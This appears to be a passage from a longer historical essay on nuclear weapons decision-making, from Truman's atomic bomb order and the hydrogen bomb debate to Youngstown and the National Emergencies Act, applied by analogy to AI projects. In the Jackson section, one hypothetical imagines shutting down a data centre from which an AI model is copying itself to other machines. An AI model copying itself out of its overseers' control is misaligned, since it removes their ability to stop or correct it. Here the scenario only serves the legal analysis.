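Other historians see more of a choice. Burr quotes Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, who argue that Truman made "a real decision" among different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein, closer to Wellerstein, finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used. Robert Norris says Truman decided not to override existing plans. Bernstein and Richard Frank allow that Truman may have been deceiving himself about the target in his diary, and Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars do not share his reading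 of it. In December 1945 Truman called using the bomb "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make", but he later told a press conference that it was not a decision anyone had to worry about.

Norris's formula seems to fit best. Truman could have stopped the bombing, since the Army obeyed him both when he spared Kyoto and when he ordered a halt in August. But he would have had to raise the question himself, three months into the job, against the advice of nearly everyone who understood the subject. Wellerstein's claim about the military target is harder to establish because it depends on what Truman privately understood. If it is right, Truman's consent was defective in much the same way as Congress's.

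The written order to use the bomb supports the view that events were moving without Truman. Senior Air Force commanders asked for the order, apparently because they were unwilling to take responsibility. Groves drafted it, Marshall and Stimson approved it, and General Thomas Handy signed it. It directed the Air Force to drop the first bomb on one of four cities and further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". In effect, the order delegated in advance the authority to destroy the second city and any after it, and the timing of those attacks depended mainly on the factories and the weather.

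### The Interim Committee

Stimson created the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on the bomb, including its control after the war, until Congress could set up a permanent body. He chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as deputy. The members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Ralph Bard of the Navy, William Clayton of the State Department, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and soon became secretary of state. A scientific panel of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the committee. All four panellists helped lead the project, and Bush and Conant had run its predecessor.

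The committee could only recommend, but a new president would have found it hard to ignore a recommendation to stop or wait. On 31 May the members agreed that the best target would be a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". They also considered a demonstration or a warning but, according to *The Manhattan Project*, objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the shock would be lost. On 1 June they advised using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, and Stimson took this advice to Truman on 6 June.

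These were reasonable objections to a demonstration, but the committee was comparing ways of using the bomb and never seriously considered not using it. Only Bard dissented. On 27 June he proposed a preliminary warning so that the United States could keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". Some accounts say he made this proposal to Truman in person, but Bernstein points out that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

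### Two appeals from the scientists

James Franck and six colleagues in Chicago finished their report on 11 June 1945. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, perhaps only three or four. (The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, in August 1949.) Safety therefore depended on international control, they wrote, and other countries would find it hard to trust a proposal for such control from a country that had used the bomb in a surprise attack. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They added that even someone who thought international control was hopeless should want to delay using the bomb, because its use would start the arms race early.

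The Franck Report also answered the argument that the bomb should be used because Congress and the public would expect a return on so much money. It pointed out that the country had large stocks of poison gas, and that polls showed the public opposed using it even to speed victory. People could evidently accept paying for a weapon and then keeping it in reserve.

Arthur Compton passed the report to Stimson with his own doubts about it. The scientific panel, which included Compton, had to answer it, so the scientists' objections were heard by leaders of the project they were questioning. On 16 June the panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, but it also wanted to tell Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945). The Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice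 on 21 June.

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project in 1939, then tried to appeal directly to the president. He and 69 colleagues in Chicago wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, that the danger of a German atomic attack was over. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself before deciding.

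In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Howard Gest, who had signed a similar appeal at Oak Ridge, counted about 152 signatures on three versions of the petition. More people might have signed, but military authorities stopped circulation at Oak Ridge on security grounds, and Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures at Los Alamos, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

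Szilard reluctantly agreed to use official channels. He gave the petition to Arthur Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day of the strike order, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August. Harrison put it in a secret file, and Truman never saw it. The committee's secretary later explained that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to speak through the panel, and that Truman was abroad.

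Nichols also gave Groves a misleading summary. He wrote that the collected papers "generally support the present plans", and cited a poll of Chicago scientists in which only 15% had chosen to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan and a new chance for Japan to surrender before full use. Nichols later added the two figures and said that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting.

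Delivering the petition promptly might not have changed much. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them. Truman could have said that this roughly met the petitioners' condition, though the terms left the emperor's future unclear and did not mention the bomb. Gest never seriously expected the petition to succeed. But it was addressed to Truman, the only person who could grant it, and the general whose project it challenged controlled its delivery. Someone later compiled lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many had left the project. The historian Gene Dannen concludes that the lists were probably for retaliation.

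### Britain's consent

Britain held the only formal veto outside the American government. In the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use the bomb against third parties "without each other's consent". Britain could therefore have insisted on a warning or demonstration as a condition of its consent.

The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) show that Field Marshal Wilson told the joint committee on 4 July that the British government concurred in using the bomb against Japan, twelve days before anyone knew that a bomb would work. He added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with Truman, and the committee "took note". Stimson chaired the meeting, and Bush was a member of the committee.

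Britain was fighting the same war and wanted a share in atomic energy afterwards, so it had little reason to object. Even so, the Interim Committee had recommended on 21 June that the two governments revoke the clause.

### The order of 10 August

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. Frank, quoted by Burr, puts the total deaths between 100,000 and 200,000. On 10 August Groves told Marshall that the next bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Wellerstein 2018) pairs the memo with the diary of Henry Wallace, then secretary of commerce. According to Wallace, Truman told the cabinet that day that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out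 another 100,000 people was too horrible and he did not like killing "all those kids".

The order replaced a standing permission with a separate presidential decision each time, which is the origin of the president's sole authority over nuclear use. Truman could still approve a third bomb, and he was considering one on 14 August, hours before he learned of Japan's surrender, according to a British embassy telegram in Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017).

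Truman's order requiring his approval for any further atomic bombing took one sentence and needed no new law, so he could have given a similar order in July. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that tighter control from Washington could have spared Nagasaki, because Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to make Japan surrender. Robert Maddox replies that Japanese hardliners would have explained away a single bomb. Even if Maddox is right, an earlier order would have left the decision to bomb Nagasaki to Truman.

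### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress did not debate the bomb openly until after the war. The War Department first backed a bill that would have left the armed forces with considerable influence, and many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Truman signed a different bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the project from the Army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, oversaw the commission, which had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The Act also gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and, with minor exceptions, the plants that produced it.

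Along with these checks, however, Congress made wartime secrecy permanent. The Act restricted nearly all information about making bombs or fissionable material, no matter who produced the information, until the commission released it. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Yet Stimson had told the cabinet the previous September that "the secret will give itself away", according to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945). The eighteen members of the joint committee knew far more than Rayburn's handful had, but they still had to keep most of it from the rest of Congress.

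The law also restricted sharing with other countries, including Britain, and Burr notes that the Truman administration later blamed it for nullifying the Quebec Agreement. That agreement had been the only check from outside the American government, and Congress helped remove it while creating several internal checks.

Annual consent is the new provision that comes closest to what was missing in 1944. Had Roosevelt needed to renew his approval every December, he would have faced the question a month after Strasbourg. He would probably have said yes, because of Japan. But the Act did not require the president to give a reason for continuing, or anyone to report whether the previous year's reason still held. It gave the commission a permanent job, and the commission's first major dispute was over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon.

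## The hydrogen bomb in Washington and the first British bomb

The American government took nearly five months in 1949 and 1950 to decide to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the officials involved wrote down most of their arguments. Three years earlier, six British ministers had decided at a single meeting to build an atomic bomb. Neither country was fighting a world war, so both governments had more time to take advice than Roosevelt did. An American committee of scientists with a statutory duty to advise opposed the hydrogen bomb and was overruled, while the British ministers do not seem to have put their question to any such committee. The two cases are a rough test of whether formal expert advice can change a decision like this or mainly leaves a record for later generations to judge by.

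### Checking the alarm

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane picked up radioactivity over the North Pacific. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the Air Force sent up more planes, the British collected their own samples, and a panel chaired by Vannevar Bush, by then a private citizen, questioned the scientists who had analysed the evidence. On 19 September the panel concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb on 29 August. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson had sided with the 5% of experts who doubted it, and Truman was not certain either, but he announced the news on 23 September.

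The panel had tested the alarm carefully, but it had established only that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, about two years sooner than American intelligence had predicted. Nobody had comparable evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, which would draw its energy from fusing heavy forms of hydrogen. Supporters of an American hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super", inferred that Soviet scientists would try to build one.

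One of these supporters, commission member Lewis Strauss, argued that the United States had lost its absolute lead and needed a "quantum jump" in weapons to regain it. In early October he raised the idea with Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman told Strauss to get the issue to the White House quickly.

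### What the scientists advised

The law that created the commission also gave it a General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers appointed by the president. Robert Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included James Conant and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. The commission asked them whether the country would use a Super if it had one, and what the weapon would be worth compared with atomic bombs. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, later complained that the scientists had strayed from their field into morals and politics, but they could hardly have answered the commission's questions without doing so.

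Eight members met over the last weekend of October and heard from diplomats, weapons scientists and the military. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them that the main advantage of the Super would be psychological. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years. An atomic bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, almost certainly with the help of tritium, another form that had to be made in reactors. The only way to find out whether a design would work was to explode one. If it did work, adding more deuterium could make the explosion as large as anyone liked. A version that an aircraft could carry would devastate hundreds of square miles.

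No member would endorse a high-priority programme. The committee was not against nuclear weapons in general, since the same report asked for more fissionable material and for atomic bombs suited to the battlefield. Its members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super:

- Conant, Oppenheimer and four others wrote in a majority annex that the United States should never build it. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide", and hoped that American restraint would set an example.
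- Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" in a minority annex, but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who cheated.

The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he would need to hear some good arguments before he could recommend against the programme. Hewlett and Duncan say it never became clear whether Oppenheimer discussed this letter with the others. The report opposing the programme mentions Seaborg's absence but not his view, although he was the one adviser who leaned in favour.

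### Shared premises, opposite conclusions

The five commissioners then split three to two, but their memorandum to Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), shows that they agreed on the science. All five accepted that a Super would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, that it would take at least three years to build, and that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time. They also accepted that around ten explosions might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and that by 1956 a Super programme might not enable the United States to destroy a much larger area than it could by putting the same materials into atomic bombs.

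From these premises, Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against development "at this time" and wanted Truman to say so publicly. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, then go ahead with development if that failed and the Defense Department agreed.

Across the various papers, the opponents' case ran roughly as follows:

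1. Anyone who used a weapon this large would kill civilians on a scale that no military aim could justify.
2. The United States could already answer any Soviet attack, even one with a hydrogen bomb, by using its stock of atomic bombs.
3. An American programme would not deter a Soviet one, whereas restraint might revive talks on international control.
4. The programme would take scientists, uranium and reactor capacity away from better atomic bombs.

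The advocates replied with premises of their own:

1. Soviet scientists knew the principle and would probably go ahead whatever the United States did.
2. International control had little prospect, so restraint would risk handing the Soviet Union a monopoly.
3. Such a monopoly "would be intolerable", as the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) put it, because it would frighten America's allies and embolden its enemy.
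4. One big explosion was morally no different from many smaller ones that did the same damage.
5. The country therefore had, at the least, to find out whether the weapon was possible.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The opponents' second premise concerns how much damage each side could do, and the commission's own figures supported it. The advocates' third premise concerns how people would feel if only Moscow had the bigger bomb, which physicists could not determine. The advocates turned out to be closer to the truth about Soviet intentions, since both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. American restraint would therefore have had to persuade a Soviet government that was already starting its own programme.

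Smyth's argument depended less on guessing Soviet intentions. He pointed out that Truman could more easily reverse a decision not to proceed than one to go ahead at full speed, and he wanted an early review. Waiting was risky if the Soviet Union was racing, but the risk from a few months' delay would have been modest because nobody yet knew how to build the weapon.

### Pressure from Congress

The Joint Committee pushed to speed up the secret weapons programme, although a legislature might be expected to slow one down. McMahon told the commissioners that the country could never have enough atomic bombs. He said the scientists' report made him sick, and after reading it he sent Truman a five-thousand-word letter warning that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got the Super first.

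His committee held its main policy hearing on 20 January 1950, with Bradley and a Defense Department official, Robert LeBaron, as the witnesses. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the members were close enough to agreement to send Truman a recommendation that day. McMahon waited because the committee had heard only from the military side. A week later they questioned the commissioners, who were no longer willing to defend the advisory committee's position.

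The public heard about the dispute mainly through leaks. Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned the Super on a local television programme on 1 November, and the *Washington Post* reported his remark two and a half weeks later. Truman then ordered an end to the leaks, although the commissioners and McMahon had urged him to tell the country about the issue himself. By late January the story was front-page news. Officials felt that the publicity had made calm deliberation impossible, and they treated it as a reason to hurry.

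### Three men and ten minutes

On 18 November Truman had asked three men to study the question: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. Lilienthal wanted a real inquiry into the weapon's purpose. His staff found that the Defense Department took the commission's technical data but provided almost no information about military needs in return. Paul Fine, a commission analyst, estimated that unless hydrogen bombs were very large, they would destroy scarcely more than atomic bombs made from the same materials. He asked whether there were enough targets for weapons of that size, and the military members of the working group did not give him a detailed answer.

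On 13 January the Joint Chiefs finished a critique of the advisory committee's views, but they also saw no need for a "crash" programme. They wanted to find out whether a Super would work and to start some planning for production, and they thought it folly to argue that one weapon was more moral than another in war. Lilienthal asked permission to show the critique to Oppenheimer's committee, but was told that Truman considered it "confidential advice to the President". The scientists, who had stated their case in October, therefore could not read the critique or respond to it.

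The three men met on the morning of 31 January. Acheson read out the conclusions of a draft by his aide Gordon Arneson. Under the draft, the commission would determine whether the weapon was feasible, and Truman would decide whether to produce it only after a study of national policy. Johnson got the clause postponing that decision removed. Lilienthal objected that nobody had examined the country's reliance on weapons of mass destruction. Acheson found little to disagree with in this objection, but thought the pressure from Congress was too great for any delay.

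They also discussed who should carry out the policy study. The draft left out the chairman of the commission, partly because the commission was legally required to keep the Joint Committee informed.

The group reached Truman at about 12:35 and left before 12:45. Lilienthal began to explain his objections, but Truman interrupted to say that a quiet examination would have been possible without Senator Johnson's remark, and that with so much excitement he had no choice. In the announcement he issued that day, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he said he had directed the commission to "continue" its work on atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The word "continue" made a large new commitment sound routine. Still, Truman told the public about his decision the day he made it, which no president had done for the atomic bomb.

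### From feasibility to production

Two days later the commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs was a Soviet spy. Fuchs, a physicist, had discussed early ideas for a hydrogen bomb while working at Los Alamos during the war. Two generals concluded that he might have brought the Soviet Union much closer to one than anyone had thought, and on 24 February Johnson asked Truman for an "all-out program". Smyth told the other agencies on 1 March that he knew of no recent intelligence that justified changing the scope of the work. But on 10 March Truman ordered the commission to prepare to produce the bomb's materials in quantity. The report he approved warned that tests could not come any sooner and might fail.

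In December John Manley, the secretary of the advisory committee, had asked whether the nation could decide to find out if a Super was possible and then avoid building it. The same worry appears in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council policy study that Truman ordered on 31 January. Its terms of reference include the question of whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" that come later. Johnson's deletion mattered a great deal because the study did not reach Truman until April, a month after he had told the commission to prepare for production.

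Nobody yet had a workable design. In February Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, told visitors from the Pentagon that the people working on the atomic bomb in 1940 had been surer of success than those now working on the hydrogen bomb. In August Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was "still impossible to say" whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. The design the advisory committee had considered did not work. Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better approach in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The committee's five-year estimate proved sound only because of this approach, which none of its members had thought of in 1949.

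### Six ministers in London

On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, set up GEN 75, a committee of ministers that he informally called the "Atomic Bomb Committee". Unlike similar committees, it did not report its discussions to the full cabinet, and ministers outside it may not have known it existed, according to doc.surf's *Gen 75 Committee*. *What's the Context?* (Bennett, 2022) quotes the historian Peter Hennessy, who detects an "atomic bias" in all its deliberations.

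Even so, the committee argued about money in October 1946, when Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the president of the Board of Trade, objected to the cost of a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a British bomb whatever it cost, and Bennett quotes him as wanting a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". Attlee then took the decision to a new committee, GEN 163, which met only once, on 8 January 1947. Six ministers attended, not including Dalton or Cripps, and they approved the bomb.

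Attlee later said he had thought some of his cabinet colleagues could not be trusted with such secrets. This is a fair reason for keeping the matter from twenty people, since the government was worried about spies and still hoped for American cooperation. But it does not explain why Dalton and Cripps were absent, since they already knew about the programme. They were also the ministers most likely to ask whether a nearly bankrupt country could afford it.

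The British ministers were under a different kind of pressure than Truman was. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a bomb, and few people doubted that a British bomb would work, because British scientists had helped build the American one. The United States had just cut off most cooperation through the 1946 Act, and Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. This was a serious strategic argument, but it did not require the decision to be made within days or by only six people.

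Parliament was not told of the decision to build a bomb, but it had shown interest in the subject. Atomic energy comes up about 150 times in its records for 1945 and 1946. When Churchill, then leader of the opposition, said in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, no one challenged him. Members might therefore have approved the decision if Attlee had asked them. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *United Kingdom*, the government first disclosed the decision on 12 May 1948, and only obliquely. In reply to a question, the defence minister said that Britain was developing all types of modern weapons, including atomic ones, and declined to add anything. William Penney, the physicist who led the work, had heard of the decision only in May 1947, four months after ministers made it.

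Britain funded its bomb through the Ministry of Supply, under headings that did not identify the project. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was astonished to find that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on it without telling Parliament. Attlee did not have Roosevelt's excuse of a world war. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952, a few weeks before the first American hydrogen bomb test.

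British experts did have a limited channel for advice, the Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy, which had existed since August 1945. That November one of its members, the physicist Patrick Blackett, wrote a paper arguing that a British bomb would make the country less secure. Margaret Gowing later printed it in *Independence and Deterrence*, her official history of the project. Attlee dismissed the paper on the grounds that Blackett was a layman in political and military matters. McMahon made the same complaint about Oppenheimer's committee. But American law gave Oppenheimer's committee a standing role, so the commission had to pass the committee's report to Truman or explain why not, while Attlee could ignore Blackett's objection.

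### What the advice changed

The American scientists did not change the final outcome, since both governments built the weapon. But defenders of formal advice can point to the advisory committee's report, which probably delayed the American decision by about three months and helped limit the first order to research. Without the report, the commission would have had difficulty opposing the Super. In January Lilienthal reminded Acheson that if the commission had backed it in November, nobody would have considered the larger issues at all. The report also gave Smyth the argument, against congressmen who wanted a crash effort at Los Alamos, that such an effort would harm work on better atomic bombs.

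These gains did not last. The March order came within six weeks, and Lilienthal had not got the inquiry he wanted during the three months of delay. Two cases also cannot show what a British committee would have achieved. If Attlee had asked a committee whether a bomb would work, it would have said yes. A committee with a wider brief might have supported Dalton and Cripps on the cost, but the same six ministers could have overruled it.

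Hewlett and Duncan suggest that the American advisers weakened themselves by opposing the Super on moral grounds, because they lost their immunity as technical experts and became open to political attack. This may be right about tactics, but the advisers' real disagreement with McMahon was about whether the country should want the weapon. A purely technical report to Truman would have given it a better than even chance of working, which most readers would have taken as encouragement.

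Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, used the committee's declassified report when he wrote *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* in 1975, and judged that the committee had been basically correct. Readers can now check the committee's reasoning against what happened, including its weaker guesses. The committee doubted, for example, that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade, but the first Soviet test of a full-scale design came in 1955. The report helped very little in 1950 because it stayed secret until 1974. On the day of the decision, Lilienthal also told the committee's members that they had to keep silent in the public debate. When some of them spoke of resigning, he urged them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest.

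Oppenheimer's accusers were the first people to make formal use of the record. Kenneth Nichols, who as a colonel in 1945 had given Groves a misleading summary of the scientists' petitions, was the commission's general manager by 1953. That December he sent Oppenheimer a list of charges that questioned his loyalty and cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in 1954 the commission, chaired by Strauss, took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. Any scientist whom the government later asked for candid written advice could see what had happened to him.

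## The steel seizure case and the emergency statutes

Nobody went to court over Truman's order to develop the hydrogen bomb, which took nothing from anyone who could sue. When he seized most of the country's steel mills two years later, the owners sued at once, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. American lawyers still start from that case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when they ask what a president may do alone in an emergency. A president running a crash AI project would face the same question if a private company refused to hand over something the government wanted.

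### The seizure

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract. Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, but its report did not settle it, and the union called a national strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April 1952. The United States was fighting in Korea, and a few hours before the deadline Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the mills. In the order, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), Truman reasoned that nearly all weapons and the Atomic Energy Commission's programmes needed steel. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

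Two statutes let the president take private property under certain conditions. One was the Defense Production Act, but the government's lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". They argued instead that Truman had "inherent power" to act, because even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation. A district judge rejected this argument on 30 April and ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. An appeals court suspended the order the same day, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

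Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorized this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in labour emergencies. Black also held that Truman's constitutional role as commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property to keep factories open. Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that Truman was only keeping Congress's defence programmes going until Congress could decide what to do.

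The union then struck for 53 days. The strike hurt arms production, but the damage seems to have fallen short of the national catastrophe that the government had predicted from a much shorter strike.

### Jackson's categories, applied to a data centre

Black wrote the Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, but a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general, became more influential. Jackson argued that a president's powers are not fixed and depend heavily on what Congress has said about the matter. He sorted cases into three groups.

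Suppose that a president, alarmed by a report about a rival, orders the defence secretary to take over the data centres that a leading AI laboratory uses. (Since the laboratories rent most of their computers, the owners would mainly be cloud companies.) The same order could be strong or weak in law, depending on Congress:

- Congress might have passed a law that lets the government take computing capacity in a declared emergency. If the president followed its terms, presidential authority would be "at its maximum", and Jackson thought courts should presume such a seizure valid. The owners could demand compensation, but they would probably not get the machines back.
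- Congress might have said nothing either way. The president would then have to rely on the office's own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on "the imperatives of events". A two-day order to shut down a data centre from which a model was copying itself to other machines might well survive. An open-ended takeover to build the government's own model would be harder to defend.
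- Congress might have voted down a bill to allow such takeovers, or laid down a procedure that the president ignored. Presidential power would then be "at its lowest ebb", and a court could uphold the order only by finding that Congress had no say in the matter.

If Congress had passed no law about data centres, the government would presumably argue that the order belonged in the twilight zone. Jackson's reasoning about the steel mills suggests that this argument would be hard to sustain. He concluded that Congress had not left the field open, because it had already made three sets of rules for getting supplies from private industry or protecting the economy. Some of those rules have since lapsed or changed, so a court would have to review the statutes again, and the result is not obvious.

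Truman's lawyers also argued that since he had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, he could seize the steel mills to supply them. Jackson wrote that no doctrine seemed to him more "sinister and alarming" than one that let a president gain power over the country by sending its forces abroad. A president who entered an AI race by executive decision, and then cited the race to justify taking a company's computers, would be making much the same argument.

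*Youngstown* is less useful for challenging a project that takes nothing by force. The steel companies knew about the seizure, objected to it and could afford excellent lawyers. But the firms that built the atomic bomb factories were willing contractors, and an AI laboratory might also agree to work for the government in secret. Then there might be nobody who both knew enough to sue and had suffered the kind of injury courts require. Jackson did not expect too much of judges, and wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

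### The National Emergencies Act

Truman's steel order cited a national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950. That emergency was still in force more than twenty years later, when a Senate committee began to study what would happen if it ended. The committee discovered that three other emergencies were also still in force, declared over a banking crisis, a postal strike and foreign trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end the old emergencies and control new ones.

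The Act does not define an emergency, and the president does not have to prove that one exists. The president signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress, publishes it and names the statutes to be used. A declaration lets the president use emergency powers that Congress has placed in other laws, but creates no powers itself. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in its *Fact Sheet Reforming the National Emergencies Act* that there are more than 130 of these powers. They include powers to control industrial production and to close communications facilities.

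The duty to publish is an improvement on the 1940s because a president can't use these powers under a secret emergency declaration, though presidents can still keep draft orders secret until they sign them. Congress and the affected companies at least learn which law the president is relying on, which they need to know to challenge the action.

Congress also included two provisions to stop emergencies from lasting for decades. Under the first, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president notifies Congress that it will continue. This safeguard is weak because the person who holds the powers decides whether to keep them. The second looked stronger. Under the official text on GovInfo, each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency within six months of its declaration and every six months after that. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members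 were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with emergencies.

Congress did not keep up the reviews for long. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee twice reviewed the emergency that President Carter had declared over the hostage crisis in Iran. Its chairman, Frank Church, had helped lead the committee that proposed the Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such review until 2005. Congress now seems to read the provision as letting members seek a vote every six months without requiring one, and no one outside Congress can make it do more. Carter's emergency is still in force, one of more than forty that POGO counted.

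### Chadha and the border wall

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses and which the president can't veto. The Supreme Court ended this power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, to stay in the country, and the House had voted on its own to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can make this kind of change to people's legal rights only by passing a law, so both houses must agree and the president must have a chance to veto it.

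*Chadha* invalidated the legislative veto, and Congress had to amend dozens of statutes. In 1985 it changed the National Emergencies Act so that ending an emergency took a joint resolution, which the president can veto, instead of a concurrent resolution. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, said that if Congress and the president disagreed, they would reach "the same point of impasse" with either kind of resolution. This was true only because *Chadha* had already made the concurrent resolution legally ineffective. If every member votes, ending an emergency over the president's objection now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, compared with 218 and 51 under the original Act.

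On 15 February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency on the southern border after Congress had given him far less money for a wall than he wanted. The declaration gave him access to military construction funds. Members of Congress tried twice to end it.

| Date in 2019 | Chamber and question | For ending it | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | House, first resolution | 245 | 182 | Majority |
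| 14 March | Senate, first resolution | 59 | 41 | Majority |
| 26 March | House, override of the veto | 248 | 181 | 286 |
| 25 September | Senate, second resolution | 54 | 41 | Majority |
| 27 September | House, second resolution | 236 | 174 | Majority |
| 17 October | Senate, override of the veto | 53 | 36 | 60 |

According to Congressional Research Service figures, opponents of the emergency won a majority in all six votes. But they fell 38 votes short of an override in the House and seven short in the Senate. Under the original 1976 procedure, the emergency would have ended on 14 March, less than a month after it began. Instead, it lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

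By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced sixteen resolutions to end emergencies. Only one had become law, a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency that Biden signed in 2023. A House majority can also prevent votes on these resolutions, as it did in 2021 when the House suspended the Act's fast-track procedure for resolutions against the Covid-19 emergency.

### The tariff ruling

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 more than any other emergency law for economic purposes. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad, the president may block, regulate or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. IEEPA would be well suited to stopping foreign investment in an AI laboratory or the rental of its computers to foreign customers.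 It would be much less useful for running the laboratory, because it mostly covers transactions.

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. In February he announced tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing an emergency over illegal drugs. In April he added tariffs on imports from nearly every country, citing trade deficits. That month he raised the new tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and to 125% the next day. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

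On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, he argued, it does so expressly and with limits.

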